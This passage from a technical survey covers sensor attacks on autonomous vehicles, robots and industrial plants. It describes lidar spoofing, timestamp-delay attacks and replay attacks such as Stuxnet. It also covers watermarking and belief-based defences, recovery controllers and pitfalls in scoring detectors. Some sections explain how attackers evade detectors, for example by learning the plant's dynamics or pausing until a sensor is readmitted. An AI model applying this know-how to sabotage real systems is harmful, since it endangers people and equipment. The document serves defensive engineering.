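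Checking for consistency over time did not stop the attack, because the attacker can move the false points gradually. In one simulated sequence, ten injections over two seconds made a car at an intersection appear to accelerate towards the victim, and the tracker's test accepted eight of them. In another, five injections in one second made the car ahead appear to pull away on a motorway, which could lead a cruise control system to speed up.

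The attack also evaded the specialised defences. CARLO missed at least 92% of the successful attacks for every detector, and SVF, which adds information from the lidar's front view to the detection model, missed 90%. Hallyburton and colleagues did not test LIFE, which compares objects and features between a stereo camera and lidar, but they argue that it would fail because it checks agreement in the image, where the false points fit, and measures camera depth at only a few places. The LIFE paper acknowledges that the method can't detect false points behind or very near existing objects.

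These tests don't establish that CARLO would have missed the attack that made Apollo brake hard. The tests of CARLO, SVF and Shadow-Catcher placed all the false points between 5 and 16 metres behind the real car, but Hallyburton and colleagues put the points in front of the car when they attacked Apollo. With a fake object in front, the returns from the real car seem to pass through it, which is what CARLO looks for.

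The physical evidence is also limited. The researchers moved false points towards and away from a target car with real equipment, but both the victim's lidar and the spoofing device were stationary, so they did not show that an attacker can keep the laser on a moving victim. For Apollo, they altered recorded data and replayed the resulting commands in a simulator.

Hallyburton and colleagues offer no defence of their own, but the geometry suggests that a check needs a second measurement of distance for each object the lidar reports. Radar measures distance directly, and a camera can estimate it from apparent size. A car 1.5 metres tall spans about 3.4 degrees of the view at 25 metres and 2.7 degrees at 32 metres, so a camera could in principle detect a 7-metre displacement, though cars differ in height. A neighbouring vehicle sees the target from another angle, so false points that fit one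 vehicle's frustum will usually fall outside the other's. These checks would still need to be tested against an attacker who knows about them.

### Late data with a current timestamp

Sensors can also disagree because one of them is late. Fusion software pairs each camera image with the lidar scan that has the closest timestamp. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) presents DejaVu, an attack that makes old data look current. The attacker needs access to the vehicle's internal network, and can then disturb the shared clock, falsify timestamps or resend old scans as new ones. Each scan is genuine, so checking its contents alone may reveal nothing wrong.

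Shahriar and colleagues measured the damage with mean average precision (mAP), a detection score from 0 to 100. They tested MVXNet on recordings made at about ten frames a second and BEVFusion on a different dataset.

| Delay | MVXNet, cars | BEVFusion, cars |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 88.8 |
| Camera, one frame | 84.1 | 82.2 |
| Lidar, one frame | 9.7 | 30.5 |
| Both, one frame | 9.7 | 9.6 |

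The fall from 84.1 to 9.7, a drop of 88.5%, may include cars that were still detected but in the wrong place, because a detection counts only if the predicted box overlaps the true one closely enough. This benchmark usually requires a 70% overlap for cars. If a 4-metre car shifts by 1 metre relative to the sensor, which takes a tenth of a second at 36 kilometres an hour, the overlap is only 60%. Placing a car a metre from its current position matters less when the car is 50 metres away than when it is 5 metres away.

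Delaying MVXNet's camera input by up to five frames hardly changed its score, so the detector was making little use of the camera. This matters to a verifier because a system with two sensors can effectively base its decisions on only one. In that case, the camera won't correct a false lidar reading unless a separate check compares the two.

Tracking depended on the camera instead. A three-frame camera delay reduced the accuracy score of a tracker called MMF-JDT from 82.1 to 22.1. When both sensors were five frames late, their data still matched and the score was 80.9. Comparing the two streams would not expose a delay applied equally to both, so detecting it would require a trustworthy clock or a sensor outside the attacker's control.

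In a simulator running Autoware, an open-source driving system, a car given old lidar data failed to detect an oncoming truck and collided with it. In another run, the car braked for a vehicle that had already passed. Shahriar and colleagues have not tried the attack on a real vehicle, where an attacker would also have to cope with irregular network delays.

Recommended defences include authenticated timestamps from secure hardware, sequence numbers and several independent clocks. These protect against an intruder on the network, but a compromised sensor unit may still sign a false time. A vehicle can also compare the movement visible in the lidar data with readings from its wheel and inertial sensors. If the lidar stream is delayed, it shows the car braking later than those sensors do.

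Another defence is to detect the timing mismatch from the sensor data. *Detecting Temporal Misalignment Attacks in Multimodal Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2026) presents AION, which learns how camera and lidar features normally change together. It then looks for a shift between them using dynamic time warping, a method of finding the best alignment between two sequences. AION's AUROC averaged 0.95 for delays to either sensor alone and 0.92 for most attacks on both. These scores are good, but at ten frames a second the operator would still need to combine evidence from many frames to avoid constant false alarms.

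Fusion can also compensate for a delay. *Timealign* (Song, Peng and colleagues, 2024) uses earlier lidar frames to predict what the missing current frame would contain. The method is designed for ordinary transmission lags. Against DejaVu, the software would first have to detect that the data is late, despite a timestamp that marks it as current.

### How much testing fusion has had

Khan, Islam and Hasan reviewed 48 studies of attacks on the perception of self-driving cars, published between 2019 and 2025. Only seven attack sensor fusion, and three of those falsify a single sensor. Sixteen of the 48 studies propose fusion as a defence, often without showing that it would stop the attack in question. Only 15 include real-world tests. They attribute the shortage of fusion attacks partly to the resources needed to synchronise several attacks or gain access to commercial systems. The small number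 of published attacks is therefore weak evidence that fusion is secure.

They also simulated a combined attack by adding a pedestrian to a camera image and a matching cluster of points to the lidar data. The detector reported a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, higher than the 0.43 it gave to a real car in the scene. It is unclear how much the image contributed to this result, which makes the demonstration less convincing. The researchers call the detector a PointPillars fusion model, but PointPillars is normally a lidar-only detector, and Hallyburton and colleagues classify it as one. The researchers also inserted both fakes in software, so they did not have to deal with the camera's infrared filter or the timing of real laser pulses.

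Such an attack may be hard to carry out if the attacker uses a separate signal for each sensor. The authors estimate that the false image and false points have to coincide within about 10 to 50 milliseconds and match in position. Adding radar would give the attacker a third signal to synchronise. The review also cites work by Zhu and colleagues (2024) in which physical objects interfere with camera, lidar and radar together. An object needs no synchronisation, because all three sensors observe it at the same moment.

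## Probing a suspect sensor and responding to an alarm

The passive checks described so far compare a reading with a prediction or with another sensor's reading. An active check changes what the machine does, or what its sensor emits, and tests whether the next reading shows the effect. It can catch some attacks, such as replay, that leave no discrepancy for a passive check to measure.

### Why recorded readings pass a passive detector

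The documented case of replay is Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010. At a uranium enrichment plant in Iran, it raised the pressure in the centrifuges and replaced the true measurements with recordings of earlier ones. *Detecting integrity attacks on control systems using robust physical watermarking* (Weerakkody, Mo and Sinopoli, 2014) explains that recordings from a system in steady state have the correct statistics, so traditional detectors accept them. The attacker doesn't need to know the plant's equations.

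A baseline that includes the controller's commands might seem to solve this, since old readings shouldn't match new commands. But the controller computes its commands from the replayed readings, so it may soon issue the same commands as it did during the recording. Liu, Mo and Johansson, in *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, give the condition for this. When the replay starts, the controller's estimate of the state differs from its estimate at that point in the recording. In a system with one state, each step multiplies the difference by

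(*a* + *bL*)(1 − *K*)

Here *a* is the share of the state that carries over to the next step, *b* is the effect of a command, *L* is the controller's response to a deviation, and *K* is the weight the estimator gives a new reading. With *a* = 1, *b* = 1, *L* = −0.5 and *K* = 0.6, the factor is 0.2, and a mismatch of 10 units falls below 0.1 in three steps. After that, the detector raises alarms no more often than in normal operation. If the factor exceeds 1, the mismatch grows and a passive detector detects the replay.

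### A secret variation in the commands

Mo and Sinopoli proposed a remedy in 2009. The controller adds a small random variation *w*, which the attacker can't predict, to each command. This watermark affects the machine, so a genuine reading must contain its echo. For a system with one state,

*y*ₖ₊₁ = *ay*ₖ + *b*(*u*ₖ + *w*ₖ) + noise

The variation *w*ₖ has a mean of zero and a variance of *s*², and it is independent of everything before it. The only term in the next genuine reading related to *w*ₖ is therefore *bw*ₖ, so the covariance between that reading and *w*ₖ is *b*·*s*². A replayed reading was recorded before the controller chose *w*ₖ, so its covariance with *w*ₖ is zero.

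Suppose *b* is 1, the standard deviation of *w* is 0.5 and that of the reading is 1. The expected covariance is then 0.25. The verifier estimates it by averaging the products of each *w* and the next reading. During a replay, the average of *n* products has a standard error of 0.5/√*n*. With 36 samples this is about 0.083, so 0.25 is three standard errors from zero.

An automatic alarm needs more samples than that. If the verifier sets the threshold halfway between 0 and 0.25, a test on 36 samples misses about 7% of replays and flags about 9% of genuine data. With 144 samples, both error rates fall below 0.5%. Collecting them takes 2.4 minutes at one reading a second, or about five seconds at 30 readings a second.

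The verifier can also look for the watermark in the residual, as *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) describes. The software predicts each reading from the full command, including *w*, and subtracts the prediction from the reading to get the residual. A genuine residual contains only noise, while a replayed one has a covariance of −*b*·*s*² with the watermark, because the prediction includes the effect of *w* and the recording doesn't.

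### What the watermark costs

The variation disturbs the machine all the time, whether or not anyone is attacking it. Control engineers often measure performance by the average of *Wx*² + *Vu*², which penalises both deviations from the target and large commands. For one state, the formula in Liu, Mo and Johansson's survey puts the added cost at

Δ*J* = (*V* + *b*²*S*)·*s*²

where *S* is the cost of correcting a deviation of one unit. Suppose the system in the worked case holds its value when left alone, its sensor is exact, and *W* and *V* are both 1. The watermark then raises the cost from about 0.98 to 1.63, an increase of two thirds. Halving the standard deviation of *w* cuts the added cost to a quarter, but the test then needs up to four times as many samples.

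An operator can reduce the disturbance from the watermark by using it only part of the time. Naha, Teixeira and colleagues (2022) limited the average number of watermarked commands in normal operation and found that the best policy has two thresholds on the estimated probability of an attack. The controller adds the watermark above the lower threshold and declares an attack above the upper one. A good replay produces no evidence while the watermark is off, so the estimated probability must also rise with the time since the last check for the controller to know when to turn it on.

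Liu, Mo and Johansson also describe a scheme that does not alter the commands. A secret filter scrambles each sensor's output, and the receiver reverses the scrambling. The scheme does not affect control when there is no attack, but it protects only the signal path after the filter. If radio energy enters the thermometer's wiring before the filter, the filter scrambles it just as it would a genuine signal.

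Watermarks have also worked on real equipment. *DynaMark* (2025) used reinforcement learning to vary the watermark's strength, and it distinguished replayed readings from a stepper motor's true response in real time. *A practical physical watermarking approach to detect replay attacks in a CPS* (2022) describes a trial on the WADI water distribution system.

### Watermarking a robot that works from images

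A camera image has no single gain *b* from which to calculate the expected echo. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues, 2026) trains two neural networks instead. The first compresses each colour-and-depth image into 64 numbers. The second predicts how those numbers will change over the next four frames, given the commands the robot actually received, including the watermark. The method uses the differences between prediction and image to update a running estimate of the probability of a replay.

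They tested this in simulation on a robot arm that had to reach a target while avoiding a moving human arm. The attacker could replace the images with a recording, but could not see the watermark or alter the robot's joint measurements. The detector caught 29 of 30 replays, with a median delay of 1.23 seconds. In the remaining run, it had already raised an alarm before the replay began. It also raised a false alarm in 6 of 30 clean runs (95% confidence interval 8% to 39%), a rate too high for a robot that stops whenever the alarm sounds.

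Without the watermark, the same detector caught none of 30 replays. This is limited evidence for watermarking because the result follows largely from how the detector works. The estimated probability of a replay rises only when the residuals fit the replay model better than the normal one. With no watermark, the two models predict the same residuals, so the probability can't rise whatever the images show. Another passive detector might have caught some of the replays.

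### What a watermark cannot establish

A watermark shows that a reading responds to the machine's current commands, but not that the reading is accurate. If an attacker makes an incubator's thermometer read 2 °C low, the reading still rises whenever the secret variation adds heat, so its covariance with the watermark stays the same. A sensor trojan that adds a constant error would also pass this test, while one that freezes the output would fail.

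The method also depends on keeping the variation secret. Khojasteh, Khina and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, consider an attacker who can read and replace both the sensor readings and the commands. The attacker first watches for *L* steps (here a number of steps, not the controller's gain) and estimates how the system behaves, in this case the number *a*. The attacker then takes over and calculates each false reading *v* from the command that the controller has just issued:

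*v*ₖ₊₁ = *âv*ₖ + *u*ₖ + noise

Here *â* is the attacker's estimate of *a*. The command *u*ₖ already includes any watermark, so the false reading contains the watermark's expected effect. The detector's residual is the noise plus (*â* − *a*)*v*ₖ, so only an error in the estimate can expose the attacker.

Khojasteh and colleagues analyse a detector that checks whether the variance of the residuals stays within δ of its normal value. In the long run, they prove, an attacker who uses ordinary least squares escapes detection with a probability of at least

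1 − 2/(1 + δβ)^(*L*/2)

where 1/β is the average square of the false readings. With δ = 0.1 and β close to 1, as in one of their simulations, about 80 observed steps give the attacker at least a 95% chance. In the simulations, an attacker who had watched for only 8 steps did better than one who replayed a 20-step recording.

A random signal in the commands can still help by making the system harder to learn. In another simulation, it lowered the attacker's success for any given period of observation. But the signals had three and four times the standard deviation of the system's natural disturbances, so running them continuously would put a heavy burden on the system. Strong noise can even help some learning methods by making the system's response easier to distinguish. The analysis also assumes that the defender knows *a* exactly and the attacker starts without it, so an attacker who already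 has the plant's documentation would need less time.

*Revisiting a Watermark-based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber-Physical Attacks* (Rubio-Hernán, De Cicco and García-Alfaro, 2016) re-examined Mo and Sinopoli's scheme. Liu, Mo and Johansson report that the scheme failed against an attacker who exploits the physical behaviour of the system, and that Rubio-Hernán and colleagues then proposed using several watermarks. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues describe another option, a "moving target" that changes the system's dynamics over time, so an attacker's estimates would go out of date. The simplest precaution is to encrypt the link that carries the commands, though this does not protect against an intruder inside the controller.

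### Secret patterns in lidar pulses

A lidar already probes its surroundings with every pulse, so it can vary its pulses secretly without disturbing the vehicle. It calculates distance as half the pulse's travel time multiplied by the speed of light. If an attacker's pulse is one microsecond early or late, the false point appears 150 metres from its intended position, and placing it within half a metre requires a timing error below about 3.3 nanoseconds. If the lidar fires at random times, an attacker who can't predict them produces scattered points instead of the shape of a car.

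Pulse fingerprinting adds a pattern to the lidar's pulses, such as a secret gap between two pulses, and the receiver rejects returns that lack it. An attacker could detect the pattern and repeat it. But if the pattern changes unpredictably with every pulse, the attacker can't send a copy until the original reaches their equipment, so the false point can't appear closer to the lidar than that equipment.

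An attacker may not need to match the pattern. Zhang, Luo and colleagues cite work by Jin and colleagues, who used electromagnetic interference on several lidar components to alter the data or switch the sensor off. Interference that enters the electronics after the pattern check would bypass that check. A mirror also defeats the check, because it returns the lidar's own pulse with the secret pattern intact.

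Hiding an object should be easier than creating a false one, because a flood of light only has to overwhelm the genuine return and needs no pattern. The receiver may reject every false pulse and still have no measurement of a pedestrian hidden by the light. It should then report "no valid measurement" for that direction. If it reports empty space, the pedestrian will be missing from the sensor data even though the check against false objects worked.

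### From the alarm to a safe state

After an alarm, the machine has to confirm that something is wrong, identify the suspect sensor, stop using it, estimate the missing value from other sources, and reach a safe state before the false reading causes harm. Each step takes time, and detection has already used some of the time available.

Suppose the grocery robot from the threat list is moving at 1.5 metres a second towards a kerb 3 metres ahead. If it needs 0.4 metres to stop, it must start braking within about 1.7 seconds after its position reading becomes false. A detector that takes 1.2 seconds leaves about half a second before the robot must brake. The robot should therefore slow down at the first alarm and confirm the alarm while moving slowly, since halving its speed doubles the time left. Slowing down does little harm if the alarm is false, so the threshold for slowing down can be lower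 than the threshold for a full stop.

Some machines can stop without knowing which sensor is false, if they can rely on the few measurements that stopping requires. Parameshwaran and colleagues' robot arm switches to a separate controller that ignores the camera and uses the joint measurements to bring the arm smoothly to rest. During replay attacks without this controller, the robot came within 3 centimetres of the human arm in 20 of 30 runs. With it, the robot never came that close, and the average final speed fell from 14 centimetres a second to 0.3. Two of the 30 stops came before the attack started. The trial does not show what happens if the person keeps moving after the robot has stopped.

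### Keeping a belief about each sensor

A machine that has to keep moving must determine which sensors it can still use. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (Andersson and Dán, 2026) presents a method that keeps a "belief" about each sensor, which is the estimated probability that someone is falsifying its data. The method probes a sensor when this belief is uncertain and stops using the sensor when the probability is too high.

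The test system is a simulated cart that balances a pole, a standard problem in control research. A wheel encoder measures the cart's position and speed, a camera measures its position and the pole's angle, and an inertial unit measures acceleration and the pole's rate of rotation. The software combines these measurements, so its position estimate depends on the encoder and the camera, and its speed estimate depends on the encoder and the inertial unit. The method stores these dependencies as a graph. A CUSUM detector raises a separate alert for each estimated quantity, and the method treats a quantity as compromised if any sensor contributing to it is under attack.

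It then updates the belief π for each sensor with Bayes' rule:

π′ = π·P(alerts | attacked) / [π·P(alerts | attacked) + (1 − π)·P(alerts | not attacked)]

A simplified example uses only the position and speed alerts. Suppose each sensor starts with a belief of 10%, the detector misses 30% of compromised quantities, and it raises a false alert for 5% of sound ones. The new beliefs are:

| Alerts | Encoder | Camera | Inertial unit |
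|---|---|---|---|
| Position and speed | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Position only | 19% | 51% | 5% |

Two alerts point to the encoder because it is the only sensor that contributes to both quantities. A position alert alone makes the camera the main suspect, but at 51% the source is still undecided, so a probe is useful.

To probe the camera, the software uses a short store of past measurements to calculate a second estimate of the state without the camera. It then looks for the command that would produce the largest difference between the next readings predicted from the two estimates. The command must also keep the cart and pole within safe limits whichever estimate is right. After sending the command, the software compares the new reading with both predictions and updates its belief.

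A probing command can show which of two state estimates is right only if its effect depends on the state. For example, a push on the cart affects an upright pole differently from a leaning one, so it can separate two estimates that disagree about the angle. In a linear system, the push changes both predictions by the same amount, so it can't show which is right. A watermark also works in linear systems, because it tests whether the reading responds to the command at all.

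Probing pulls the cart away from its target, so the method probes only when a belief lies between two thresholds. Andersson and Dán justify this with a simpler model in which an observer chooses between two sensors, the more accurate of which carries a larger penalty for use. They prove that if the immediate gain in accuracy outweighs the extra penalty, the best long-term policy also uses the more accurate sensor. For the cart, they optimised the thresholds. Tuning against simulated attacks gave a range of 50% to 59%. Tuning on data without attacks gave a range so narrow that the method never probed, and they used this passive version for comparison.

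Each attack scenario ran 50 times, for ten simulated seconds each time. The attacks added a constant error to the encoder alone, to the encoder and the inertial unit with a two-second overlap, or to all three sensors in turn. The other methods tested were three filters that give suspicious readings less weight, and one that ignores every sensor after an alarm and relies on prediction. Some of these kept the pole up when the encoder attack lasted half a second, but in the longer attacks all of them dropped it in every run because their predictions drifted. Both versions of the belief method, probing and passive, failed significantly less often. The probing version did better, especially when the attack involved several sensors.

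Andersson and Dán gave the rival methods some advantages by retuning the three filters for each attack and sending the prediction method a signal when the attack ended. The benefit of probing was clearest after the encoder attack stopped while the attack on the inertial unit continued. The passive version kept treating the encoder as suspect, while the probing version cleared it sooner and could use it again.

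The attacker in these tests added fixed errors and did not adapt to the method. The update also assumes that attacks on different sensors are independent, which is wrong if one supplier fitted trojans to several of them. In the simplified example, if an attacker falsifies the encoder's position reading but not its speed reading, the pattern of alerts wrongly implicates the camera. The full system has more evidence, since a sound pole angle would suggest that the camera is working properly, but a tester should still try to make the method exclude a healthy sensor.

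### Why the original controller can be too slow

Once the machine has excluded a sensor, it needs a substitute for the missing value. The software can calculate the present state from the last trusted readings and the commands issued since then. Those readings must predate the attack, because the readings taken between its start and the alarm are false.

The easiest next step is to feed these estimates to the original controller, but this can fail. The machine has already drifted during the detection delay, and a controller designed for routine corrections may take a long time to bring it back. Meanwhile, the error in the estimates keeps growing without the excluded sensor, so a slow controller uses increasingly inaccurate estimates and may also miss the deadline.

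*Learn-to-Respond* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a recovery controller called SeqRec. One neural network estimates the current state from trusted past data and the commands. A second network uses that estimate to plan a sequence of commands for reaching a given target. The machine carries out only the first command, then the network plans again, using any sensors that are still sound.

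One test of SeqRec used a simulated drone flying at 100 metres whose altitude reading was 20 metres too low. Without a response, the drone climbed past 110 metres and kept rising. At the time of comparison, the drone was at 99.67 metres with the original controller running on estimated values and at 99.83 metres with SeqRec. In a test with a shorter detection delay, SeqRec had returned the drone to the target by the 20th control step, or 0.2 seconds, while the original controller had not.

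A difference of 16 centimetres hardly matters at that height, but it can matter on the ground. Liu, Zhang and colleagues also drove a small four-wheeled vehicle round a turn while its position reading was off by half a metre. With the original controller, the vehicle recovered too slowly and hit an obstacle, while SeqRec brought it back to its path.

SeqRec depends on a detector to identify which sensors are giving false data and when the attack began. In the experiments, recovery started after a preset delay instead of a real alarm, so the results don't include the effects of a late or wrong diagnosis. If the software dates the attack too late, it treats some false readings as trusted data. The study also ends when the machine reaches its target. A recovered drone still lacks a sensor and its errors keep growing, so it has to use the time gained to land or hand over control.

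### When the response does the harm

A wrong response can be worse than the false reading. The operator can compare the two in a simple calculation. If *p* is the probability of an attack, *F* the harm of an unnecessary response and *M* the harm of ignoring a real attack, responding causes less expected harm when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

The alarm threshold should depend on where the car is, because an unnecessary stop does more harm in some places than in others. Suppose ignoring an attack does 19 units of harm. If an unnecessary stop on a quiet street does 1 unit, the car should stop there when the probability of an attack exceeds 5%. If an unnecessary one in the fast lane of a motorway does 6 units, the threshold rises to 24%.

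The calculation fails when the attacker wants the response. If someone shines a laser at a delivery robot to make it stop, the alarm is correct because the sensor is being falsified, but stopping the robot does what the attacker intended. The attacker doesn't need to produce a believable reading and can easily repeat the attack. Zhang, Luo and colleagues list braking, stalling and changing lanes among the possible effects of false radar objects, so a vehicle may respond in ways an attacker wants even without an alarm. Repeated alarms can also lead staff to switch the detector off, which makes a different attack easier.

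An attacker can also use the first alarm to make the machine switch to its fallback. If a car relies on its camera whenever the lidar looks suspicious, the attacker can disturb the lidar just before the car reaches a printed patch. The fallback therefore needs its own threat list, and a drastic response should require evidence from a source that the same attacker is unlikely to control. Where possible, the machine should remove only the suspect data, as the robot arm's software did in the previous section when it masked parts of the image.

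The available responses differ between machines:

| Machine | Stop | Continue with reduced function | Hand over to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Safe in a parking space, dangerous in a fast lane or on a level crossing | Slow down, leave more distance and use the remaining sensors to reach the roadside | Works only if someone in the car is alert, or a remote operator has a working link |
| Drone | Impossible in the air, since cutting the motors causes a crash and hovering needs sound sensors | Land at once, or fly a short route on the remaining sensors | A pilot can choose where to land but can't replace the fast stabilising loop |
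| Industrial plant | Often possible, though some processes must keep cooling or stirring | Run at a lower rate with wider safety margins | Often practical, because slow processes leave time to read a gauge on site |

Reduced function is usually the best first response for a car or a drone, because both are already moving when the alarm comes. A plant can more often stop, but a shutdown may be costly and slow to reverse, which makes it attractive to an attacker who wants to halt production. The safe state also depends on the process. Closing every valve keeps a tank from overflowing but may cut off a reactor's cooling water.

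Handing control to a person takes time, and that person needs information the attacker hasn't falsified. If a driver needs five seconds to take over, a car at 108 kilometres an hour travels 150 metres in that time. An operator who sees only the data the controller receives is no better informed than the controller, and Stuxnet exploited this by replaying recordings of normal readings. The alarm should therefore show which measurements are suspect and which independent source to check, such as a mechanical gauge or the view through the windscreen.

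The machine also needs a rule for when to trust the sensor again. SeqRec returns to the observed values as soon as the detector stops reporting an attack. An attacker can therefore pause until the machine accepts the sensor, then start again. It is safer to readmit the sensor only after its readings have matched independent sources for some time and it has passed a new probe, and to lengthen that period after each new alarm. However, this keeps a healthy sensor out of use for longer after a false alarm, which matters most for a drone that has no spare.

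## Testing a detector before relying on it

A supplier's report on a detector usually gives a detection rate, a false alarm rate and a summary score such as the AUROC. To decide whether to accept the detector, a buyer needs to know how many alarms the staff will receive, how many will be real, and how much harm an attacker can still do. The buyer can calculate some of these figures from a good report, but needs further tests for the rest.

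### How many alarms will be real

A detector that makes one decision a second makes 86,400 a day. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, about 86 of those decisions are false alarms, or one every 17 minutes. Suppose an attack occurs once a month and the detector catches 90% of attacks. In 30 days the staff receive about 2,592 false alarms and on average 0.9 real ones, so roughly one alarm in 2,900 is real. In general, the share of real alarms is

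*Ad* / (*Ad* + *F*)

where *A* is the number of attacks in a month, *d* is the probability of catching one, and *F* is the number of false alarms in that month. Better detection hardly changes the result. Even a detector that catches every attack gives one real alarm in about 2,600. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 2.9 million decisions.

False alarms often come in bursts, because a residual that is too high now is usually still too high a second later. If a typical burst lasts ten seconds and the software reports it once, the staff see about nine false alarms a day, and about one alarm in 290 is real. The buyer should therefore ask whether the supplier counted each burst as one false alarm or counted every high residual in it.

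Benchmarks understate the share of a detector's alarms that would be false in a real plant, because attacks fill so much of the benchmark data. *SRLR* (2025) reports that attacks make up about 12.14% of the test points in SWaT, a water treatment recording. Consider a detector that flags 90% of attacked seconds and 0.1% of normal ones. On SWaT, 99% of the seconds it flags would belong to an attack, but in a plant with one ten-minute attack a month, only 17% would. Even 17% overstates the detector's usefulness, because one attack produces hundreds of flagged seconds but is only one event that the staff need to know about.

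### How point adjustment rewards random alarms

Many published scores depend on point adjustment, a rule that counts every point in an attack interval as detected if the detector flags any of them. This is partly reasonable, since an operator needs only one alarm per attack. But the rule counts the interval's other points as successes too, and these can outweigh many false alarms in the score.

Suppose a recording has 1,000 points, of which 100 form a single attack, and a detector flags 5% of all points at random. On average it flags 5 attack points and 45 normal ones. The chance that it flags at least one of the 100 attack points is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, so the adjustment almost always counts all 100 as detected.

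| Scoring | Attack points credited | Attack points missed | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 5 | 95 | 45 | 10% | 5% | 0.07 |
| Point-adjusted | 100 | 0 | 45 | 69% | 100% | 0.82 |

Longer attacks make this worse. A detector that randomly flags one point in 1,000 would flag at least one point in a 100-point attack less than 10% of the time, but it would almost certainly flag one during SWaT's ten-hour attack and receive credit for all ten hours.

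*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021) showed that the effect of adjustment is as large on real benchmarks. On SWaT, a random score reached an F1 of 0.969 with adjustment and 0.216 without it. Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison in *Position* alongside published detectors.

| Detector | SWaT, adjusted F1 | SWaT, unadjusted F1 | WADI, adjusted F1 | WADI, unadjusted F1 |
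|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| MERLIN (finds unusual subsequences) | 0.93 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Anomaly Transformer | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| GDN | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Principal components (PCA) | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

With adjustment, the random detector beats all the others on both datasets. Without it, MERLIN does no better than random on SWaT. A detector that flags every point in SWaT also gets an F1 of 0.22, so that is the baseline for judging any SWaT score.

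PCA, the simplest real method in the table, has the best unadjusted scores. Sarfraz and colleagues also trained a one-layer linear model to imitate GDN's output, and it scored 0.808 on SWaT, compared with 0.810 for GDN. A buyer should therefore ask how a simple method performed on the same data before paying for a complex one.

### What recent papers report instead

*Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back* (2026) still reports point-adjusted scores, but adds a stricter score that gives credit only if the first alarm comes within the first few time steps of the attack. *SRLR* reports adjusted and unadjusted scores side by side, so readers can see when the adjustment matters. It made little difference in the paper's power-grid test, where it raised the F1 of four detectors by less than 0.02 each.

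*Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) recommends a composite F-score for cases where one warning during an attack is enough. The score combines the share of attacks detected at least once with the share of flagged points that fell within an attack. The random detector in the example above detected its one attack, but only 10% of its flagged points fell within that attack, so it scores 0.18 instead of 0.82.

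Another option is to cut the recording into windows and score each one without adjustment. *PhaseNet++* (Bommireddy, Bandaru and colleagues, 2026) did this on SWaT, using a test set of 2,080 normal windows and 546 attack windows. The threshold was set to flag 1% of normal validation windows, but it flagged 5.3% of normal test windows. With windows of about 100 seconds, that is about 46 false alarms a day.

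This protocol is better than point adjustment and lets readers check the arithmetic. A recall of 91.87% on 546 attack windows gives about 502 correct alarms, and 5.3% of 2,080 normal windows gives about 111 false ones. The precision should be about 82%, but the paper reports 90%. The reported figures can't all describe the same test set, so the paper is more useful as an example of a protocol than as evidence of how well the detector works. A buyer should ask every supplier for the raw counts and repeat this calculation.

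### Thresholds, repeated runs and leaked data

A detector looks better in testing than it will be in service if its developer chose the threshold after seeing the test attacks. *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back* tries every possible threshold and reports the highest F1. Sarfraz and colleagues also used the threshold that worked best on the test data, to match the papers they were comparing, though they say they are not happy with the practice. An operator can't choose a threshold this way because the attacks the detector has to catch haven't happened yet.

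A threshold set on normal data may not produce the intended false alarm rate. Shi and colleagues applied two scoring rules to the same GDN residuals on the HAI recordings and set each threshold to flag 0.5% of normal data. The rule with the higher AUROC (0.89 against 0.84) had a false alarm rate of 2.19%, more than four times the target, while the other had a rate of 0.51%. The first rule also caught 72% of the attack data, compared with 38% for the second, so a buyer who compared only detection rates would choose the first and get more false alarms than expected.

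Choosing the best of several runs has a similar effect. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested random detectors on 250 recordings with one anomaly each, using the scores that have replaced point adjustment. A single random run came within 10% of the best real detector on at most 11% of the recordings, whichever score Lyu used. When Lyu kept the best of 41 random attempts, the results depended heavily on the score:

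| Score | Recordings where one random run nearly matched the best real detector | The same, for the best of 41 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 (credits alarms close to the anomaly in time) | 11% | 98% |
| AUROC | 4% | 60% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 2% | 8% |

A random detector's AUROC averages 0.5, but it varies widely when each recording has only one anomaly, so some runs score well by luck. Its precision varies less, staying close to the share of anomalous points, which is typically 0.34% in these recordings. Lyu recommends precision-recall scores and asks researchers to disclose how many runs they tried. Affiliation F1 can mislead even without repeated runs. In *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025), a random detector scored 69 out of 100 on SWaT, above PCA's 62, although PCA's AUROC was 0.92. Precision-recall scores are also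 imperfect, because they depend on the share of attacks in the data and will be lower in a plant that is rarely attacked.

Data can also leak between training and testing. For most of their detectors, Ozbek and colleagues split the SWaT data randomly, with 70% for training, 15% for setting the threshold and 15% for testing. Each normal test record therefore had a 91% chance of having a near-copy, the record just before or after it, in the training data. A ten-minute attack would also have about 90 seconds of its records in the threshold data and another 90 in the test data, so the threshold was set using the same attacks that appeared in the test.

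For one detector, Shi and colleagues kept the recording in order, chose the threshold on the first half of the attack period and tested on the second half. They also discarded several windows at each boundary when they divided normal data. A buyer should insist on both precautions and make sure that each attack falls entirely on one side of the split.

### What operating data, testbeds and simulation can show

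No single kind of test measures both false alarms and harm well. Urbina and colleagues used all three kinds and rate them roughly as follows.

| Evidence | False alarms | Harm from attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Operating data | Best source, because it includes the wear, weather and maintenance of real service | Poor, because nobody can safely attack a working plant to see what happens |
| Physical testbed | Partly useful, but a testbed is smaller and simpler than a working plant | Partly useful, as long as the attack doesn't wreck the equipment or endanger people |
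| Simulation | Poor, because it contains only the disturbances its designers included | Best source, because testers can run any attack as often as they like |

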